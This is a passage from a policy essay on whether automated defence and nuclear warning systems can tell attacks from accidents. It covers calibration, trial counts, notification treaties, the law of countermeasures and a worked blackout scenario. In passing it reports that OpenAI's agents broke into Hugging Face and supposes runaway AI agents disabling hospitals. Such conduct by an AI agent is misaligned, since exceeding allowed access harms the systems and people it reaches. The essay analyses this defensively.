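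A few clues should change the system's answer, such as the technician's reply on the telephone or the supplier's record of an update. The answer should stay the same whether the alarm is titled "abnormal reading" or "possible breach", and whether or not the technician has a foreign name. A fourth version would leave out every clue that could show the cause, much as Damani and colleagues removed the relevant paragraphs from their questions. The system should then abstain and ask for the missing records.

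Because the testers create the scenarios, they can calculate how much each clue should matter. Suppose they tell the system that one in ten of these stoppages is an attack, and they set up the scenarios so that the door records show no sign of the technician in 60% of attacks but only 3% of accidents. The likelihood ratio is 20, so finding no sign of the technician should raise the probability of attack from 10% to 69%. A system that jumps to 95% is giving the clue too much weight. If it then receives a second report copied from the same door records, its answer should not change, because the report adds no new evidence.

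The same scenarios could test the Delft floodgate network or a language model. Players in the simulated nuclear crises never had to state the chance that an escalation was accidental, but a system in these tests would have to give a probability every time. Testers should keep all versions of a scenario out of the training data, or a system may have memorized that the waterworks scenario ends with a mistyped setting.

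### What to measure

Testers should report how often a system mistakes faults for attacks separately from how often it misses attacks. If a system flags 2% of faults and misses 10% of attacks in a test with 1,000 of each, about 98% of its alarms are correct. If only one event in 1,000 is an attack in real use, the same error rates mean that only about 4% of its alarms will be correct.

Calibration also has to hold at a realistic base rate. Testers can estimate whether it does by giving each fault in the results more weight, but a single extra error can then change the estimate substantially. If the system had flagged one of the 1,000 faults as an attack, about 47% of its alarms would be correct in real use. If it had flagged two, 31% would be. A test therefore needs many more faults than attacks.

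Cost-weighted loss shows whether a system is useful for a particular response. The table uses the costs from the earlier laptop and plant examples, the 2% and 10% error rates, and a rate of one attack in 1,000 events.

| Policy | Average cost per event, isolating a laptop | Average cost per event, shutting down a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | $20 | $500 |
| Respond when the system flags an attack | $4 | $10,040 |
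| Always respond | $100 | $499,500 |

The same system saves money on laptops and would be disastrous if it controlled the plant. A single accuracy figure would hide this.

To judge abstention, testers need to know how often the system abstains and how accurate it is when it answers. A system that is wrong on 8% of events when it must answer every time will still be wrong on 8% of the rest if it abstains on 30% at random. If its error rate on the rest falls to 2%, it is abstaining on most of the events it would have got wrong. In the matched scenarios, most abstentions should be on the versions with missing evidence. Testers should also record how long the resulting searches take and whether they settle the cause.

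Two separate tests should cover cases in which attacks and faults look alike. In the first, skilled attackers who know how the system works try to make their intrusions look like worn parts or bad updates. In the second, real faults produce the signs of an attack, as when one overheated motor cut several supposedly separate telephone lines in 1961. Testers should not average these results with those from other tests, because nobody knows how often such cases will occur. The result against skilled attackers applies only to the methods they tried, and testers should report how much time and access the attackers had.

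### How many trials a claim needs

If a system never mistakes a fault for an attack in n independent trials, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. A system with a true false-alarm rate of r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of raising no false alarms in n such trials, and this chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

| Trials without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
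|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To support a claim of one in a million, developers therefore need about three million trials without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in all. At one event a day, three million trials would take more than 8,000 years. The supercomputing centre in Illinois, which still had nearly 14,000 alerts a day after automatic blocking, would reach three million in about seven months, but many of its alerts had the same cause, so they were not independent.

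Simulation can produce three million trials quickly, but they may not be independent. If testers generate them by changing the names and times in 50 basic scenarios, the results may provide little more evidence than 50 trials, which could only support a claim that the rate is below about 6%. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will work, and testers must start again after a major change to its software.

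Combining two detectors that each err one time in 1,000 gives an error rate of one in a million only if their errors are independent, and confirming that rate directly would take about three million joint trials. A more realistic plan for most organisations is to limit the system to actions for which they can tolerate its being wrong one time in 1,000.

The same formula applies to missed attacks. If a system catches all of 60 staged attacks, it could still miss up to 5% of similar attacks. No number of past trials can put a limit on the miss rate for new kinds of attack.

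### Incidents without a reliable label

All these measures assume that someone knows the true cause of each event, but many real incidents remain unresolved. Suppose an organisation's records contain 1,000 incidents, of which 20 were attacks, 780 were faults and 200 have no known cause. Leaving out the unresolved incidents gives a base rate of attacks of 2.5%. The true rate could be from 2% to 22%, and testers should report results for both ends of that range.

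Investigators could instead give each unresolved incident a probability, such as 30% attack. Training with the Brier score would teach the system to state 30% for similar incidents. This is better than forcing investigators to choose between attack and accident, but the system will copy any bias they have. Several people should judge each incident separately, without seeing the system's verdict. Otherwise, a good score may only show that the system agrees with people who relied on it.

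Some labels that look certain will be wrong, because organisations record an undiscovered attack as a fault or do not record it at all. Stuxnet's victims, for example, could have labelled months of sabotage as ordinary wear. If a new system correctly flags such an attack, the test will count that as a false alarm.

Secrecy and publicity distort the records further. The Dutch water sector would not release its data on attacks and failures, while the false report of a Russian attack on an Illinois water district made national news. A database built from press reports would contain too many dramatic cases and too few ordinary ones. Bowers and Selby quote a similar warning about seismic data, that recordings of nuclear explosions are not a random sample because most come from a few test sites. A government planning a secret test would probably choose a different place and method.

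Organisations usually investigate only the events that a detector flags, so they learn little about the attacks it misses. They can correct this by also investigating a random sample of dismissed events each month, just as thoroughly. If 200 such checks found no attacks, the share of attacks among dismissed events would probably be below 1.5%. At a centre that dismisses 14,000 alerts a day, up to 210 of those alerts could still come from attacks, so the checks would have to continue for years to support a stronger claim.

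## Rules on what must be established before escalation

Even if a system reports its uncertainty well, somebody still has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. Some existing laws and agreements require a government or company to tell others what it has detected, some hold a state responsible for a wrong accusation, and some reserve certain decisions for people, but very few specify how strong the evidence must be.

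### Telling the other side before knowing the cause

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if those systems or their communications show signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, and Russia took over the Soviet side of it.

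The duty applies as soon as a radar detects an unidentified object, even if the government does not yet know whether the cause is a fault or an attack. The apparent jamming of the northern radars in 1967 would also have triggered the duty if the agreement had existed then.

The weakness is that a government has to tell a rival that part of its warning system may not be working, while it half suspects that rival of an attack. Each side also judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report, so it can easily keep quiet about an alarm that ends after ten minutes.

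The agreement also requires advance notice of some missile launches. Norway, which was not a party, still gave notice of its research rocket in 1995, but the warning probably never reached the Russian radar operators. A notification rule therefore needs to cover who receives the message and how quickly they pass it on.

China is not a party either. On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps for managing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States had broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and had last met China to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. Requiring all three countries to report unexplained warnings would be a modest first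 step, since it would not limit anyone's weapons.

### An alert channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a similar system for AI, in which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted and that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the talks.

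Within a week, the US and Chinese governments had both announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Bessent described the wider AI dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

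The announcements omit most of what the channel needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The agreed wording does not define an incident, whereas the 1971 agreement at least lists the events that trigger a call.

The channel should carry questions as well as alerts, because a developer's government may not know that it has anything to announce. OpenAI did not know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended. If the same thing happened between two countries, the victim's government could ask the other side to search its developers' records.

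A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate operation as an accident, so a claim of accident should come with records that outsiders can check.

### A suspicion within 24 hours

The European Union's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations in fields such as energy, water, health and cloud computing to report significant incidents of any kind, including faults. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the organisation must send the authorities an early warning that indicates, where applicable, whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report with the likely root cause is due a month after that. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late.

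For some of the incidents described earlier, 24 hours would have been more than enough. Cloudflare's engineers identified the faulty file about two hours after the first errors, and staff working on the Australian census ruled out a theft of data within about seven hours. But federal investigators did not clear the Illinois water district's contractor until nearly two weeks after the report of a Russian attack. The sabotage at Maroochy went on for weeks before anyone recognised it, and the cause of the Oldsmar incident is still disputed. A day is usually enough when the company holds the decisive records, but often too short when the answer depends on an outsider or when an intruder is hiding.

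Suppose companies report 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are attacks. After 24 hours they suspect malice in 70 of the attacks and 180 of the 900 faults, so only 28% of their suspicions are correct. After 72 hours they suspect malice in 85 of the attacks and 45 of the faults, so 65% are correct.

This need not do any harm, because the directive requires only a suspicion, but others may later treat that suspicion as a finding. In Illinois, a state centre's unchecked report became national news as soon as it leaked. A yes-or-no answer makes this more likely, since a company that puts the chance of an attack at 5% and one that puts it at 80% may both tick "yes". National authorities could reduce the problem by asking for a rough probability, accepting "not yet known", and requiring the company to confirm, change or withdraw its suspicion at 72 hours.

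The early answer is worth keeping because an authority that receives six reports of failing pump controllers in one night can ask whether all six use the same software, which none of the companies could find out alone. The authority should also remember that a company may prefer to suspect an attacker if it broke its own service, or to call an attack a fault if it neglected its security.

### Before blaming another state

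Governments have looser guidance for blaming each other. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by them. Under one norm, a state dealing with a cyber incident should consider all relevant information, including the larger context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. The experts also wrote that states should substantiate their accusations, and that activity coming from a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government.

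That last point would have been good advice in 1998, when the teenagers' trail ran through an internet provider in the Emirates. The norm's reference to context is less reliable, because the context in 1998 was a military build-up against Iraq, which led investigators to suspect the wrong culprit. The norm also sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so a government could comply by considering everything and still reach the wrong conclusion.

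The law of countermeasures makes a mistake more costly. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is allowed because it responds to another state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001, in articles that are not a treaty but that courts and governments widely rely on:

- The aim must be to make the other state meet its obligations again. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
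- The response must be in proportion to the injury, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible.
- The injured state should normally demand that the other state stop, and offer to negotiate, before it acts. It may skip some of this to protect its rights in an emergency.

In its commentary, the commission adds that a state relying on its own assessment acts at its own risk. If the assessment is wrong, the state may itself be responsible for a breach, even if the mistake was honest. This makes it legally riskier to escalate in response to a fault, though how much riskier in practice is doubtful, because few such disputes reach a court.

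The law on countermeasures fits escaped AI tests badly. A company's actions do not normally count as its government's unless the government directed or controlled them. If a foreign company's runaway AI agents disabled a country's hospitals, that country might therefore have no state against which it could lawfully take countermeasures. It would have a better case if the foreign government knew about the agents and let them continue, but states disagree about how far a government's duty to stop such harm extends.

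A separate rule, called necessity, allows a state to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger without showing that another state did anything wrong. The state must have no other way to protect that interest, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. The rule suits cases where nobody yet knows whether the cause is an attack or an accident, for instance when disabling one foreign server is the only way to keep a power grid running. A government that could have blocked the server's traffic at home would not meet these conditions.

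### Who decides, and on what information

The rules on nuclear weapons mostly concern who makes the decision, and have much less to say about what that person must know.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress put a related policy into the defence act for 2025, which says the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes positive human action. The review went further, because "informing" covers the warnings and assessments that reach the president before any decision. But a later administration can replace a policy review, while changing the act takes a new law.

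For other weapons, the main American policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not require anyone to approve each shot, though people often describe it as requiring a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some human-supervised defences that must react to sudden attacks. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an automatic counter-attack of the kind Edward Snowden described.

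In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes this as only a starting point. Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met on 19 November 2026, according to Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second commitment is much narrower, because an armed drone that fires on a patrol boat when its sensors malfunction might start a war without being part of a major operation. So far the commitment rests on Bessent's account rather than an agreed text.

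One condition for escalation in Russia's published doctrine is "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. A revision in November 2024 applied the same phrase to a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the Russian border. The doctrine does not define "reliable". It could mean a satellite warning that radars have confirmed or, as in the older Soviet procedure, nuclear explosions on the ground. The launches added in 2024 are harder to judge than ballistic missile launches because a radar track of a cruise missile does not show whether it carries a nuclear warhead.

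### Is a human in the loop enough?

Most of these commitments apply to the last step, when somebody orders a launch or a strike. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks whether being "in the loop" also covers assessing early-warning information, and what it would mean if the president learned about events only from screens driven by a language model. The president would still make the decision, but would base it on information selected by the model.

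The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, makes a similar case in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so it could affect how leaders detect a threat and what they think an opponent intends. The organisation calls questions of human control "insufficient" because it is unclear what control means if leaders rely on AI's assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have no time to do otherwise.

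*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, goes further and argues that such systems may systematically push leaders towards aggression. That is plausible, but the war games described earlier are weak evidence for it.

The case of the Chinese ship supports the narrower worry. People were involved throughout, but officials discovered the error only when they went back to the underlying intelligence. A person is a useful check mainly when they can look at evidence the machine has not already interpreted.

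Suppose an officer who sees the original sensor data recognises 90% of false warnings, while one who sees only an AI's summary recognises 10%. Adding a second officer who reads the same summary raises that 10% to at most 19%, and to less if the summary misleads both officers in the same way. A group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, has asked nuclear states to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force and to allow more time to check whether information is reliable. The second request would probably do more to prevent a war started by a false alarm.

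People working without AI also make mistakes, and AI could prevent some of them. Agahi (2026) gives three examples in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Another system could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. A third could search sensor readings for patterns that indicate a broken instrument.

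These are good uses, and the second might have helped in September 1983, when a satellite's software mistook reflected sunlight for rocket motors. The third would not have caught the false warnings of June 1980, because the sensors were working and the fault was in a computer that passed on the results. Agahi also warns that an AI system may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

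AI is more useful for checking a warning than for deciding what it means, but officers still need to know how often the checking software is wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to hold regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews of how weapons might be used by accident or without authority, and to extend these reviews to AI. Such a review could test whether officers have the time and information to reject a false AI assessment, since a promise to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee that they will.

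### A possible requirement

None of these rules sets out what a defensive system or its operators should have to establish before escalating. A workable requirement could have five parts:

1. The system states the probability of an attack and how good the evidence for that figure is.
2. It gives the best innocent explanation, in enough detail for somebody to check it. "A technical problem" is too vague, but "a faulty update from the supplier" tells the operator whom to call.
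3. At least one piece of evidence comes from a source that neither the suspected fault nor the suspected attacker could have affected.
4. The operator or system takes reversible steps first, without waiting for the other evidence, as soon as the probability passes the threshold for each step.
5. Steps that nobody can undo have a higher threshold, and a named person approves them after seeing the evidence behind the first three parts.

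The fourth part resembles the preference for reversible countermeasures. SAC and the Pentagon already had the third in 1980, when they could compare NORAD's messages with data sent directly from the sensors. The second part, the least familiar, is meant to make the system look for evidence that would prove it wrong, as the Illinois analysts could have done with one telephone call.

### Applying it to a blackout

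In a hypothetical case, three electricity substations shut down together at 2:10 a.m. and 400,000 people lose power. The substations' protective relays, which cut the current when they detect dangerous conditions, have all tripped. The logs show a connection a few minutes earlier to a server in a neighbouring country with which relations are bad.

The grid operator and its government agreed on a list of responses beforehand. They worked out the second and third thresholds from the harm each kind of mistake would cause. They set the last two by judgement, because nobody can measure the harm of starting a conflict.

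| Response | What must be established |
|---|---|
| Save the logs and telephone the relays' supplier | Nothing further |
| Block remote access to the substations for two hours | 1% chance of attack |
| Disconnect the control network and run the substations by hand | 25% chance of attack |
| Publicly accuse the neighbouring government | 95% chance that it was responsible |
| Disable the server abroad | 99% chance that it was responsible, and no way to block the traffic at home |

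About one in 50 failures of this kind in the grid's records was an attack, so the odds of attack start at 1 to 49. The system estimates that a connection to that country would appear in 60% of attacks and 6% of faults. This likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of attack to 17%. The system counts the three substations as one piece of evidence because they use the same relays and could all have received the same bad settings.

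The system therefore reports a 17% chance of attack, based on weak evidence. Its best innocent explanation is a faulty settings file from the supplier, which has a server in the neighbouring country. The system blocks remote access at once but leaves the control network connected. An operator calls the supplier, using a number from a printed list that an intruder could not have changed, and a technician drives to the nearest substation to read the relay's settings directly.

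Suppose the relay contains a file with the supplier's valid signature, and the supplier confirms that it sent that file to all its customers shortly before 2 a.m. Investigators would find this evidence in half of faults like this one but in only one attack in 50, since an attacker would have had to take over the supplier. The probability of attack falls to 0.8%, below the threshold for blocking remote access. The operator can withdraw the file, restore power and reopen the connection.

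Suppose the relay also contains settings the supplier never issued, which would happen in 70% of attacks and 2% of faults. The probability of attack rises to 88%. The operator should disconnect the control network, but the government still has no basis for an accusation. Even if it were certain of an attack, it might be only 60% sure that the neighbouring government had ordered it, so the overall chance that the neighbour was responsible is about 53%. The government can use any contact with the neighbour to share the server's address and ask for an explanation. A denial would not prove much, but a prompt offer to seize the server would be useful evidence.

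### Delay, deterrence and attackers who know the rule

The requirement allows for the time that checking takes. In the blackout, the technician's drive might take 40 minutes, and an intruder already inside the control network could shut down more substations before then. But the operator can block remote access without waiting for the technician, and further shutdowns would raise both the probability of attack and the harm from holding back. The operator could then pass the 25% threshold without any information from the relay.

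Soviet planners could wait for independent evidence, but a government that fears losing its command posts or missiles in the first minutes of a missile attack will be reluctant to accept a rule that requires waiting. Better software cannot remove that fear, but making the government's forces harder to destroy might.

A second objection is that a high threshold weakens deterrence. If a government announces that it will retaliate only when it is 95% sure, an attacker who can keep its certainty at 90% may feel safe. The government could publish the procedure but keep the threshold secret from everyone except the independent reviewers. It can also retaliate later, once it has better evidence, so an attacker would have to hide its responsibility for years.

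A low threshold for retaliation can also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much attacking raises a state's risk of retaliation. Suppose a hasty government would punish a rival after 90% of the rival's attacks, but also after 30% of comparable incidents the rival did not cause. Attacking then raises the rival's risk by 60 percentage points. If a more careful government punishes 75% of attacks and only 2% of the other incidents, attacking raises the risk by 73 points. The careful government retaliates less often but gives its rival a stronger reason not to attack. Other numbers could reverse this result, so the example shows only that lower thresholds do not always deter better.

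Attackers who learn the rule may be the hardest problem. They could plant signs of an intrusion to push the system over a low threshold, so that the operator disconnects its own substations. The cap on automatic disconnections suggested earlier for office networks would also limit this damage. Attackers could instead keep each intrusion small enough to stay below the relevant thresholds. If ten separate incidents each have a 20% chance of being an attack, and their causes are independent, the chance that at least one is an attack is 89%. The system therefore has to assess incidents together as well as individually, and check whether they share a cause, because ten failures from the same faulty update leave the probability at about 20%.

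An attacker might also set up the innocent explanation in advance, for example by breaking into the supplier and sending the harmful settings in a properly signed file. In the blackout, the supplier would then confirm in good faith that the file was its own, and the operator would reopen the connection. The operator could guard against this by having an engineer work out why the file tripped the relays before anyone installs another.
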